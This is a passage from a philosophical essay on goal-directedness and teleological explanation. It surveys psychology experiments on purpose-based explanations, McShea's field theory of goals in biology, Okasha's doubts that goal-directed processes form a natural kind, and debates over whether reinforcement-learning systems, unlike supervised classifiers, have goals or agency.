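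Another possibility was that people accept an explanation by purpose only when somebody intended the effect. A third experiment, with 36 students, described lemurs whose large eyes help them catch bugs in dim light. In one version anthropologists had bred the lemurs for large eyes, and in the other natural selection had favoured them. Acceptance of the explanation by purpose was 94 per cent for natural selection and 78 per cent for breeding, which was not a significant difference. No one accepted the answer that the lemurs had wanted large eyes. This suggests that people do not require an intention, though Lombrozo and Carey acknowledged that the students might have been used to hearing natural selection described in this way.

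They suspected that the popularity stories were too unusual. In a fourth experiment, 36 people read a single popularity story, such as the one about the claws. Another 36 first read two similar stories, in which Fred had adopted a high metabolism and then large noses for his gophers because they sold well. In the first group, 58 per cent accepted the explanation, compared with 81 per cent in the second. Repeating accident stories did not have this effect, as only 3 of 18 people accepted the explanation after reading several. The increase was therefore probably not due to hearing repeatedly about useful features.

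Lombrozo and Carey concluded that people accept an explanation by purpose under two conditions: the function must have helped to bring about what is being explained, as Wright said, and it must have done so through a process that fits a predictable pattern. They suggested that this is because explanations help us predict and control what happens next. For example, we explain a forest fire by an unattended campfire rather than by the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both.

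The first requirement supports Wright's account, since few people accepted the explanation when the function had played no part. The second is less damaging to his account than it seems, because students may have rejected explanations they thought were true. They had to say whether each answer was both true of the story and addressed the question. A student who rejected the answer about the echoes may have thought it true but unhelpful, as "Because there was oxygen" is when given as an explanation of a forest fire. Wright could then hold that his conditions make an explanation true, and that a familiar pattern makes it more useful.

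The wording also limits what the experiments show. The students judged sentences containing "because", the word Wright used in his own condition. But it is less clear that half of them would have agreed that Sally's caves are large *in order to* produce echoes. Every story was also about a useful feature of something that people had made, changed or bred, or that natural selection had shaped. None resembled the pebble in the stream or the break in the hose, so the results do not show whether ordinary speakers would share the intuitions that philosophers used against Wright.

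### Straws that became wind chimes

Wright thought that asking what a thing is for can be the same as asking why it is there. Joo, Yousif and Knobe, in *Teleology beyond explanation*, tested whether people connect these two questions. They told 800 adults about things that were made for one purpose but that a whole community had decided to use for another. In one story, metal tubes had been made as drinking straws, but everyone in the town agreed that they should be wind chimes.

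Some participants rated, from 0 to 7, whether a purpose explained why the objects look and feel as they do. They gave the original purpose an average of 4.9 and the new one 3.1. Others rated whether the objects were *for* a given purpose and slightly preferred the new one, by 4.4 to 3.9. People can therefore think the tubes are for making music without thinking that this explains their features. In further experiments, present use, the community's agreement and success at a task all affected what people thought an object was for.

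By contrast, the psychologist Kelemen (1999) had earlier found that both children and adults mostly took an object's function to be what it was designed to do. The two findings are compatible if people let a new purpose replace the designer's only under certain conditions, such as when a whole community adopts it.

This result is less of a problem for Wright than it seems, because the participants were explaining the tubes' *features*, while his formula concerns why a thing is there. "To make music" is a good answer to the question of why metal tubes are hanging from a porch in the town. The case is like the old beam that a builder keeps because it holds up the ceiling. It therefore counts more clearly against an analysis that mentions only a thing's origin than against one that also covers why the thing is kept.

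### Are rocks pointy for a reason?

Children accept purposes much more widely than adults do. In Kelemen's research, preschoolers said that mountain peaks were "to climb" and lions "for walking", although they could have said that such things were not for anything.

The psychologist Frank Keil defended a rival theory that even young children limit purposes to artefacts and living things. When he asked children why plants and emeralds are green, second graders preferred a purpose for plants and a physical explanation for emeralds. But his explanations by purpose included phrases such as "it helps there be more of them", and Kelemen objected that people mostly use "help" when talking about living things. She used the more neutral phrase "so that".

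*Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (Kelemen, 1999) reports results for 48 American schoolchildren and 16 undergraduates. They saw pictures of extinct animals and of objects found where the animals had lived, and chose between two explanations of each feature. One explanation for why the rocks were pointy was that bits of material had piled up over a long time. The other was a purpose, which for some participants was to stop animals sitting on the rocks and smashing them, and for others was to let itchy animals scratch themselves.

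For rocks, ponds and other nonliving things, first graders (aged about 7) chose the explanation by purpose 71 per cent of the time, second graders 75 per cent and fourth graders (aged about 10) 57 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for adults. The fourth graders were clearly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing only when the purpose benefited other creatures (69 per cent), not when it benefited the object itself (44 per cent).

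Kelemen repeated the study with new participants in case the first group had thought it was a game of make-believe. She first told the new children how clouds form, in purely physical terms, and asked them to think like scientists. Only the fourth graders' preferences shifted.

The implications for Wright's analysis depend on why the children chose as they did. Lombrozo and Carey describe two possibilities. Children might accept any purpose that a feature could serve, regardless of how it came about, in which case Wright's analysis would not describe their concept. Or they might have the same concept as adults but different beliefs about history, such as that somebody made the rocks pointy. Wright's analysis would then explain their mistake, since a child who wrongly believes that rocks became pointy because points keep animals off should accept the explanation.

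Some evidence supports the second possibility. Lombrozo and Carey cite work by Kelemen and Cara DiYanni in which children tended to accept purposes for the same things that they thought someone had created. They also cite evidence that children begin to take an artefact's history into account at about five, and the youngest children in the study of rocks were about seven. But the children in that study only chose between two answers, and their choices don't show what they believed about where rocks come from.

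Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, studied Romani adults in Romania to investigate whether adults reject explanations of rocks by purpose because they are older or because they have learned some science. Lombrozo and Carey cite an earlier presentation of that research as evidence that acceptance of explanations by purpose varies between cultures as well as with age.

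### Answering in a hurry

Education may teach people to reject purposes in nature without removing their inclination to accept them. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The human function compunction*, asked adults to judge explanations either at their own pace or under one of two degrees of time pressure. Those under time pressure were more likely to accept scientifically unwarranted purposes, such as that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. They did not make more mistakes about false physical explanations, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes, so time pressure had not simply made them generally careless.

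In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) found that even physical scientists accepted more unwarranted explanations by purpose under time pressure. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, academics in the humanities showed the same effect. The humanities academics accepted fewer of these explanations than college students, but no more than the scientists. The researchers inferred that specialist scientific training does no more to reduce these ideas than a long education in the humanities.

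They interpret the preference for purposes as a default that people learn to override. Liquin and Lombrozo cite these results, along with evidence that less reflective people accept more explanations by purpose, as signs that such explanations take less mental effort. At least some of the items allow another interpretation. The sun's warmth does nurture life, so a hurried reader may recognise a true connection and miss that "because" reverses it. Freezing floodwater has no such connection with hills. If so, the experiments show that people easily overlook the direction of an explanation, not that they believe the sun has a purpose.

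In either case, if a scientist accepts the statement in two seconds and rejects it after ten, her two answers are not equally good evidence of what she takes it to mean. Wright's analysis implies that the statement is false, because the sun would radiate heat whether or not the heat supported life. The unhurried answers fit his analysis better.

### What does "why" ask for?

A "why" question can be about how something came about or what it is for, so participants may prefer one explanation because they have understood the question differently from the experimenter. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, adapted Kelemen's items and asked 100 American adults what someone asking each "why" question really wanted to know. Participants said the person wanted to know the purpose in 86 per cent of answers about animals and 95 per cent of answers about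 artefacts. In 87 per cent of answers about rocks and other nonliving natural things, they said the person wanted to know how the feature had come about.

These interpretations match the explanations that adults usually prefer. Another 100 adults, who saw no "why" question, were asked which of the two questions they would rather have answered. They chose the purpose 75 per cent of the time for animals and 92 per cent for artefacts, but chose how the feature arose 80 per cent of the time for nonliving things. Joo and colleagues suggest that people who seem biased towards purposes may just want useful information. A child seeing a microwave for the first time has more to gain from learning what it is for than how it works. The same researchers developed the argument in *Understanding "Why"* (2022) and questioned whether such preferences show that people are naturally unscientific.

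The criticism is plausible for the children who chose purposes for rocks, although these experiments tested only adults. A seven-year-old may have heard "Why are the rocks so pointy?" as a question about what the points could be good for, and chosen the only answer that addressed it. The criticism explains less about the experiments with time pressure, in which people judged whole statements rather than choosing between answers. It also cannot explain the main result about Sally's caves. The question was the same in every version, but acceptance ranged from 17 to 86 per cent depending on what had made the caves large.

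### The circle that jumps

Kelemen suggests that children's broad use of purposes develops from an earlier ability to see behaviour as directed at goals. She notes that by 12 months, infants treat some moving things as acting towards goals and can predict what an unfamiliar one will do next. Her evidence includes experiments that György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues published in the 1990s.

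In the best-known experiment, from 1995, one-year-olds watched an animation of a small circle jumping over a wall to reach a large circle, until they began to lose interest. The experimenters then removed the wall and showed the small circle either making the same jump, which was now pointless, or going straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, so they had apparently expected the circle to take the direct route. A second group, who had first watched the circle make the same jumps with no wall in its way, did not look longer at the jump in the test.

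The first group seem to have used something like the test that separates the rabbit's escape from the stone's fall. They expected the movement to change when a different movement would reach the same end. They needed no face, voice or familiar animal to form this expectation, only a pattern of movement and an obstacle. (They may have expected efficient movement without supposing that the circle *wanted* anything, since looking times cannot settle that.)

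But the circle had no goal. It jumped because the experimenters made it jump, and for the second group they did so when there was nothing to jump over. Its movement depended on their choices, not on whether jumping was a way to reach the large circle, so the jump does not meet Wright's second condition unless we count the experimenters' purposes as the circle's own. Adults may make similar mistakes, if Okasha is right that people partly project human features when they speak of goals in biology. Watching the circle for longer would not have corrected the error, because the experimenters could have drawn a detour around every new obstacle. An observer would have to find out what was producing the circle's movements to discover that it was not trying to get anywhere.

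## The return of goal-directedness in biology, 2012 to 2026

People's tendency to see purposes that aren't there doesn't settle whether a swimming bacterium or a growing embryo has a goal. After the 1970s, few philosophers of biology worked on that question, and most wrote about functions instead. Okasha suggests that this was partly because cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, had gone out of fashion, while Garson blames flaws in the theories of goal-directedness. Biologists also mention functions much more often than goals, so philosophers analysing the language of biology had more reason to study functions.

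Functions don't fully explain goal-directedness, however. Natural selection explains why bacteria can find food, but it doesn't steer a bacterium while it swims. Organizational theories of function, which build on cybernetics, have recently revived interest in how living systems regulate themselves. The biologist Daniel McShea has gone further and proposed a general theory of goal-directed behaviour.

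### A bacterium in a gradient

In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) argued that all seemingly goal-directed systems share one kind of organisation, in which something moves within a larger structure that guides it. He applied this to animals looking for food, people pursuing their goals, thermostats, torpedoes, embryos and evolution. He and his colleagues now call the larger structure a "field" and their account "field theory".

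Suppose a grain of sugar dissolves in the middle of a dish of water, so that the concentration of sugar falls towards the edge. An *E. coli* bacterium in the dish swims straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It can't choose a heading, but it can detect whether the concentration has risen over the last few seconds, and when it has, the bacterium swims for longer before tumbling again. If its runs last 1.5 seconds on average towards the sugar and 1 second away from it, the bacterium spends 60 per cent of its time swimming towards the sugar and gradually reaches it.

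The gradient surrounds the bacterium wherever it goes. If a current pushes the bacterium off course, the gradient guides it back (persistence), and if it starts from another part of the dish, the gradient guides it from there (plasticity). Field theory therefore attributes both to the field. The bacterium's sensors and motors matter only as the mechanism through which it responds.

The random tumbles are also part of the explanation. McShea (2016) argued in *Freedom and purpose in biology* that goal-directed behaviour requires a balance between freedom and guidance. The bacterium could never stray and correct itself if the field completely controlled it, and would just wander if the field had no influence.

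### Turtles, beetles and two-headed worms

McShea developed the theory with Gunnar Babcock, and in 2021 they argued that guidance always comes from outside the thing it guides. The source can still be inside the organism. In an embryo, for example, gradients of molecules guide cells to the right places. The gradients are outside the cells but inside the embryo.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, distinguish three levels: the field, the thing it guides, and the mechanisms inside that thing. They argue that looking only at the mechanisms can miss the field that guides it. For instance, a complete description of a dung beetle's nerves and muscles would leave out the Milky Way, which helps the beetle roll its dung in a straight line away from the pile, so that other beetles won't steal it. Researchers found that beetles kept straight when they could see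 the Milky Way but lost their way when small shields blocked their view of the night sky.

Their other main example comes from the biologist Michael Levin's experiments on flatworms, which can regrow missing parts. Cutting off a worm's head and tail and altering the electrical state of the remaining piece can make it grow a head at each end. If someone then cuts off both heads, the worm grows two heads again, although its genes have not changed. Babcock and McShea take this as evidence that an electrical field within the body guides the regrowth.

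But they go too far when they claim that it is "always and only the field that directs". In their own example, sea turtles use the Earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where they hatched. Two turtles from different beaches swim through the same magnetic field to different places, so something in each turtle must determine which beach it is looking for. The Milky Way helps a beetle keep to a straight line but doesn't determine that the line leads away from the dung. Even with bacteria, whether a cell moves up or down a chemical gradient depends on the cell, since some chemicals attract bacteria and others repel them.

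### Counting moves towards the goal

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, proposed ways to measure persistence and plasticity in systems that people already agree are goal-directed. Their measure of persistence is how much more often something moves towards the goal than it would by chance:

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*)/(1 − *R*)

Here *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that go towards the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would go towards it if the thing moved at random. The score is 1 for perfect persistence and 0 for random movement.

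Lee and McShea applied this to recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel with a gradient of a chemical that attracts the bacteria but that they cannot digest. They divided the channel into bands and checked each bacterium's position every half-second. In one band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.27 per cent) went towards the higher concentration, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Persistence was therefore (0.5227 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.045, and it was similar along most of the channel.

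They also tested one person, who had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving a finger along a grid. Over 40 runs, the person began to feel the heat at an average distance of about 10 centimetres. Just within this range, 85 of 120 moves (71 per cent) went towards the source. The grid and its edges restricted the possible moves, so chance would have produced about 44 per cent. Persistence was therefore about 0.48. Farther away, persistence was mostly much lower. It was usually still above zero, probably because the person avoided the edges and searched systematically.

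They measured plasticity by how much farther something travels when it starts farther from its goal. They plotted path length against starting distance and divided 1 by the slope of the line. Something that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and so a plasticity of 1. For bacteria heading for one point in the channel, each extra unit of starting distance added about 1.4 units of travel, which gives a plasticity of 0.71. For bacteria heading for a point farther up the gradient, plasticity was 0.50, and for the person it was only 0.18.

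As Lee and McShea emphasise, the tasks were too different for these numbers to show that bacteria are more plastic than people. The bacterial figures also include only cells that reached the chosen point during recording. Lee and McShea thought this restriction was unlikely to bias the slope much, but it excludes many long, wandering paths, so even cells moving at random might have scored fairly well.

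Lee and McShea concluded that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. The person's persistence varied with distance from the heat, which supports the first conclusion. Their main evidence for the second is that the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity while the person had the reverse, but this relies on comparing the bacteria with the person, which they warned against. They make a better case with an imagined person who moves towards a goal in tiny zigzags. Nearly every move brings this person closer, so persistence is high, but the path is very long, so plasticity is low.

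Researchers cannot use the measures to identify a goal, because they have to choose one before counting moves towards it. The measures also cover only moves towards something, so they exclude a rabbit's flight from a fox.

### Rain running into a lake

Field theory, like the theories of Nagel's time, has trouble with the marble in the bowl. Babcock and McShea accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only minimally, because it is so simple. They also say that the sloping bank of a lake directs rain into the water persistently and plastically.

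Goal-directedness can reasonably come in degrees, but Lee and McShea's measures don't put the marble at the bottom of the scale. If the bowl were filled with syrup, the marble would creep straight down from any starting point and score 1 for both persistence and plasticity, far above the bacteria. Lee and McShea could reply that they never meant to compare such different things, or to decide which things have goals. But Babcock and McShea then need another scale to explain why the marble is less goal-directed than a bacterium. That scale might be simplicity, but it is not obvious why a simple system could not be strongly directed at its goal.

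Babcock and McShea also reply that their concept of a field is no more permissive than the concept of a mechanism, which philosophers of science apply to many different things. This is a weak defence, because nobody uses the concept of a mechanism to distinguish systems with goals from systems without them.

García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, argues that field theory misses a difference between two kinds of process. He calls a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature a "terminal" process, because it ends in greater entropy (roughly, disorder). In "targeted" processes, living things use terminal ones to stay away from that end, as when a cell breaks down sugar and uses the energy to repair itself. In his view, organisms also produce their own sources of guidance, unlike rain, which does not produce the slope of the lake's bank.

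Babcock and McShea can accept part of this, since they already allow that an embryo can contain the gradients that guide its cells. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea 2024) also distinguishes being goal-directed from being self-directed, and argues that how much agency something has depends on the number and depth of the fields inside it. An embryo has many nested fields and a raindrop has few, if any, so they can rank organisms above rain without denying that external guidance is enough for a goal. *Four false dichotomies* (McShea and Babcock 2024) rejects sharp divisions between living and non-living things and between internal and external guidance.

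A drawback of García-Valdecasas's distinction is that a homing torpedo apparently doesn't count as targeted, because it does nothing to maintain itself, even though it corrects its course much as an animal does. The distinction separates living from non-living things better than it separates things that steer from things that don't.

### Are goal-directed processes a natural kind?

Okasha doubts McShea's assumption that goal-directed systems have something important in common. He considers three settings in which people attribute goals in biology, and asks in each whether the attributions state facts, project human traits onto nature, or serve as heuristics, which can aid research without being literally true.

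The first setting is the debate between Nagel and Mayr about processes such as the control of body temperature and the development of a tadpole. Both assumed that these processes form a natural kind, a group whose members share some underlying nature, as samples of gold do. Okasha gives three reasons for doubt:

- **Biologists rarely use the term.** In a search of articles published from 1900 to 2021, he found 14,105 that used "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in the title, abstract or keywords, but only 198 were in biology journals. Neuroscience and psychology journals had the largest share.
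- **The processes have little in common.** Learning how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help anyone understand how a salmon finds the stream where it hatched.
- **People are prone to see purposes.** We may therefore group these processes together only because they all *look* to us like the work of something pursuing a goal.

The search results are weak evidence because, as Okasha acknowledges, biologists can describe goals without using the word. The third reason shows only that we could be mistaken. His second reason is the most serious, because the only obvious similarity between these processes is that they reliably reach an end point despite disturbances. He also points out that human purposes often lack this feature. Someone who takes up the piano, misses a few lessons and gives up still had the goal of learning to play.

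Okasha concludes that when we attribute goals to these processes, we state facts only if the processes share some internal feature. He rejects Mayr's idea of a genetic program because what genes do depends heavily on the conditions around them. His preferred candidate is an inner representation of the goal, which need not be conscious and could work much like a thermostat's setting. This fits human purposes well, but it covers the tadpole only if something in the tadpole's genes represents the adult frog, which is controversial. If the processes share no internal feature, Okasha thinks we should accept that we are projecting goals onto them.

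According to field theory, the feature that goal-directed systems share lies in their relation to their surroundings. Okasha looks for it inside the system, and the turtles that swim to different beaches suggest that he is right to do so, at least for some animals.

### Spiders, plovers and jays

The second setting is the study of animal minds, where "goal-directed" has a narrower meaning. Mayr or Nagel would call an insect's flight towards a light goal-directed, but researchers in this field usually reserve the term for behaviour that comes from something like a belief and a desire.

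Okasha thinks some animals probably do behave this way. If inner representations cause human behaviour, he sees no reason to deny that they cause some animal behaviour too, given our shared evolutionary history and similar nervous systems. Piping plovers, for example, pretend to have a broken wing when a predator approaches their young, and they adjust the display to the predator's position and movements. Carolyn Ristau argued that the best explanation is that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. Researchers have also attributed beliefs and desires to scrub jays because they delay hiding food if other birds are watching.

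Okasha thinks the charge of anthropomorphism is justified in other cases. *Portia* spiders hunt by making long detours, during which they lose sight of their prey. They seem to study the ground before setting off, as if planning a route. But experiments indicate that they follow a simple rule about which way to turn, based on the horizontal lines they see. Explaining the detour by a plan would therefore make it harder to discover how the spider finds its way.

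Okasha accepts that learning is probably necessary for goals in this sense, but rejects the psychologists' requirement that an animal's action be sensitive to whether it causes the reward. He thinks an animal can act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to reason that one action would lead to a particular result. He would instead count behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no simpler explanation is feasible. But the spider's detours once seemed to meet this standard, so the strength of such a claim depends on how well experiments have ruled out simpler explanations.

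### The ant on the blade of grass

In the third setting, evolutionary biologists treat organisms as agents trying to maximise their fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes. They may say that a worker honeybee eats eggs laid by other workers because she *wants* the queen's offspring to survive. Okasha doesn't think the bee literally wants this, because her nervous system is too simple and her behaviour too rigid. The statement is a metaphor for why the behaviour evolved.

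He still thinks this way of speaking is useful. Functions belong to separate traits, but the supposed goal belongs to the whole bee, so treating her as an agent assumes that her traits evolved to serve a single end, which Okasha calls "unity of purpose". This assumption is usually close to the truth, because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their genes.

The assumption can fail. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These genes help the X chromosome spread but leave the fly with less sperm. In another of Okasha's examples, a parasite called the lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip. A grazing sheep is then more likely to swallow the ant, which is what the fluke needs to complete its life cycle.

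The ant also reveals a gap in Wright's account of goals, because his two conditions can establish what a behaviour is for without establishing whose goal it is. Climbing tends to get the ant eaten, and the ant climbs because climbing has this tendency, since flukes that caused climbing left more descendants. The conditions therefore imply that the ant climbs in order to get eaten. This sounds wrong if the goal is supposed to be the ant's, but natural if it is the fluke's.

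### Does a goal need a history?

For Wright, a behaviour's goal depends on why the behaviour occurs. McShea accepts that natural selection produced most goal-directed systems in biology, but he explains their goals by how they and the fields surrounding them are organised now. On his theory, as on Nagel's, a missile assembled by accident could have a goal.

Lee and McShea's bacteria seem to support him. They swam towards a chemical they could not digest, so in that channel their swimming did not tend to bring them food. We can still observe that they were heading for higher concentrations, but to say that this behaviour is for finding food, we need to know that such chemicals have usually led bacteria to food in the past. Wright could treat this case like his plankton, with the higher concentration as the goal and finding food as the function.

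This division is harder to apply to Levin's flatworms. According to field theory, a worm that grows two heads after every cut is successfully pursuing a new goal. But selection presumably favoured regrowth because it restored worms with one head, so on a historical view the process is going wrong. To predict what the next cut will produce, we should examine the worm's present electrical state, but we can't tell from that state alone that anything has gone wrong.

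Okasha's inner representations face the same problem. They exist in the present, but we still need to know what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. If the answer is what the state indicated during learning, as Dretske proposed, or what selection favoured, then identifying the goal requires history.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, try to explain error as a lack of coordination among an agent's present goals and ways of acting, without appealing to past selection. Their main example is a well-known mistake infants make. A baby repeatedly finds a toy in one place, then watches someone hide it in another, but still reaches for the first. This reach conflicts with the baby's present goal of getting the toy. Earlier reaches partly caused it, but we don't need to know about them to see that it was a mistake. A similar account might apply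 to the flatworm if its two heads kept pulling in opposite directions. But if they cooperated well, it is hard to see what in the worm's present organisation would make the second head an error.

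## What training history says about a system's goals

Engineers can record every step in the training of a machine-learning system, whereas biologists have to reconstruct the selection that shaped a flatworm. In practice, even a complete training record can leave the system's goal uncertain, although we should be able to work out the goal from the record if, as Wright thought, a goal depends on how behaviour came about.

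### One step of training

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. Training changes these weights gradually. In supervised learning, people supply the correct output for each example. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each picture, it gave every category a probability. A procedure called gradient descent then calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusted the weights to reduce it.

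Reinforcement learning trains a network using rewards, without supplying the correct outputs. When a network playing a video game chooses a move, the game returns a new screen and perhaps some points, which serve as the reward. Training adjusts the network's policy, its rule for picking an action in each situation, so that it gets more reward.

Suppose a network has to turn left or right. It calculates a score, *s*, for turning left, and turns left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. If the network turns left, one simple rule for reinforcement learning changes the score by

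learning rate × reward × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability it had given to turning left. With a learning rate of 1 and a reward of 1, the score rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of turning left next time rises to about 0.62. Another left turn with the same reward would raise it to about 0.71. With a reward of 0, the score doesn't change. (Some networks keep separate scores for left and right. The same rule would then also lower the score for right by 0.5, and the probability of turning left would rise to about 0.73.)

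Suppose the network learns from labels instead, and the label for this situation is "left". Starting from a probability of 0.5, the score again rises by 0.5. But the rise is the same whichever way the network turned, and whatever turning left would lead to. If there is a ditch on the left, training on the label still makes the network more likely to turn left, whereas a reinforcement learner that gets no reward for landing in the ditch does not become more likely to turn left again.

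### Butlin on which systems are agents

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. He starts from Dretske's theory, on which learning lets an inner state control behaviour because of what the state indicates. Butlin objects that AlexNet meets this condition. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects that pattern to the answer "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore performs a function, as a heart does, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

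According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, which is the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. For example, suppose that opening a door in a game earns no points but leads to a chest worth 10, while a gem on the near side of the door is worth 5. Taking either prize ends the game. Q-learning, a method that helped a system learn Atari games to a human level, estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every action, it moves its estimate for that action towards

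*R* + γ × (the best estimate in the new situation)

where *R* is the reward just received and γ makes later rewards count for a little less. If γ is 0.9 and the system has learned that the chest is worth 10, its estimate for opening the door moves towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. It therefore comes to prefer the door to the gem. AlexNet could not learn anything like this, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Even if there were such an effect, its training method would ignore it.

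Butlin concludes that an agent must have learned to respond selectively to its inputs. The learning process must use information about how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and it must tend to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode. This excludes some systems that reinforcement-learning researchers study. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best isn't an agent, because playing one machine doesn't change what it faces next. The same is true of the network that turns left or right, if its turns don't affect its later inputs. A program that calculates the best route from a map its programmer supplied isn't an agent either, because it hasn't learned anything.

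Researchers' use of the word "agents" for reinforcement-learning systems is no evidence for Butlin's view, because the usage predates deep learning. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* points out that they were already using the term by 1995.

Engineers who know what a skilled game-playing system does in every situation can train a second network to make the same moves by using the original's moves as labels. The two then behave alike, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent. The original opens the door because doing so led to the chest, while the copy opens it because it learned to match its labels. He also holds that a reinforcement learner remains an agent after its training stops, because that training still explains what it does.

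This is much like saying that Enç and Adams's trained rat has a goal and its accidental duplicate does not, and it may seem just as odd. Unlike the duplicate rat, the copied network has a relevant history, since it opens the door because the original did, and the original did so because of the chest. Wright never said that all of this history must take place inside one system. Butlin replies that the copy's own learning process was insensitive to the effects of its outputs. This difference can matter in practice, because if the designers moved the chest, further training by the same method could correct the original, but someone would have to write new labels for the copy.

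### Is low error a goal?

A critic could object that supervised learning also preserves behaviour for its consequences. AlexNet answers "panda" because doing so reduces the error, just as the game player opens the door because doing so increases its score. Both outputs then seem to meet Wright's conditions for goal-directed behaviour, and AlexNet's goal would be low error.

On Butlin's account, a feature of a system has a function if training preserved it because of its effects, so the weights that make the image classifier AlexNet answer "panda" may have the function of labelling pandas. But he denies that AlexNet as a whole has a goal, because it doesn't interact with its surroundings over a series of steps.

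A goal may not require a series of steps. A gambler who pulled the lever of a slot machine once and then went home was trying to win, although her choice didn't affect any later choice of machine. Butlin could say that she wanted the money for something else, but we would probably say she was trying to win even if she had no plans for it.

The worked example suggests another way to distinguish systems with goals from systems with only functions. The label "left" strengthens turning left even if the network has never done so, because the error only measures how far the network's answer is from a label that someone has already fixed. No actual effect of a left turn has contributed. In reinforcement learning, the network has to act and its surroundings have to respond before training can strengthen the action. This is closer to what Wright meant by behaviour that occurs because of what it tends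 to bring about. On this basis, the slot-machine program could have a goal and AlexNet would have only functions. Butlin's condition would then describe a more sophisticated kind of agency than the minimum.

### Does gradient descent select anything?

Natural selection sorts a population of organisms, while gradient descent alters a single network rather than choosing among rival ones. Garson's theory of function requires a population of competitors, so a single network doesn't qualify. Reinforcement learning comes closer, because making a left turn more probable makes a right turn less probable, so the two tendencies compete. Supervised learning doesn't need to try alternatives, because it calculates which change would help.

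Wright's formula allows for an engineer choosing an untried part, and gradient descent is similar in that it needs no population. AlexNet's weights have their present values because those values help it label pictures correctly, so they satisfy the formula.

This may not count for much, because the break in the scientist's gas hose also satisfies the formula. Gradient descent, often pictured as a ball rolling downhill, differs in an important way from a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl and has no goal. The network's "height" measures how wrong its outputs are, and the procedure has to run the network on examples to find it, while the marble's height has nothing to do with how well the marble performs any task.

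Butlin relies on a different defence, from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Shea treats natural selection and learning from feedback as two separate ways for a feature to get a function, rather than looking for one definition of selection that covers every case. His reason is that both can build complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes. Butlin adds that people design training methods for a purpose, which makes it more reasonable to attribute functions to what training produces. Millikan's idea of derived functions leads to a similar result. These arguments make a good case that parts of a trained network have functions, whether or not gradient descent is selection in a biologist's sense.

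### Dung's degrees of agency

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks a simple division into agents and non-agents leaves out too much. He proposes five dimensions on which systems can differ:

- Goal-directedness is seeking certain states in many situations and maintaining them despite disturbances. At a higher level, a system compares the values of possible outcomes instead of acting from habit.
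- Autonomy is acting without someone having to start each action, and relying on what one has learned more than on what a designer built in.
- Efficacy is affecting the world without a person's help.
- Planning is making decisions that depend on one another, over shorter or longer periods.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons.

A game-playing system keeps acting without instructions, but it affects only a virtual world. A chatbot responds only when someone writes to it, and it produces only text unless engineers connect it to other software. Neither has to be more of an agent overall. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) likewise recommends thinking of agency as having several dimensions instead of looking for one definition.

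Dung intends his account to be neutral about where agency comes from. Like Daniel Dennett, he holds that a system has a goal, in a minimal sense, if attributing one helps us to predict, understand or control its behaviour. The copied game player therefore has the same minimal goals as the original. But history still matters on the planning dimension, because Dung agrees with Butlin that sensitivity to instrumental value counts only if the system has learned it. The program with the map therefore apparently does not count as planning at all, however far ahead it searches.

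Butlin went further in "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2023), where, Dung reports, he argued that some reinforcement learners act for reasons. These are "model-based" systems, which learn what each action leads to and use this knowledge to choose. Butlin argued that they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung thinks this establishes only the higher level of goal-directedness. He suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise them. He leaves open whether anything less would be enough.

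These dimensions describe how capably and independently a system pursues its goals. A system could do well on all five without our knowing which goals it had.

### The frog and the coin

Frogs snap at flies, but they will also snap at a small dark pellet moved past them. For most of the frog's evolutionary history, small dark things moving nearby were usually insects. By favouring frogs that snapped at flies, natural selection also favoured frogs that snapped at small dark things. Is a frog trying to catch flies or small dark things?

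The history of a frog's habit of snapping at small dark things supports two accounts of its goal. The habit spread because flies were nourishing, which suggests that the goal is to catch flies, or at least food. But snapping at small dark things caught flies only because they were small and dark, so the goal might instead be to catch things that look like that. More information about the past would not settle the matter, because every snap that fed a frog fits both descriptions.

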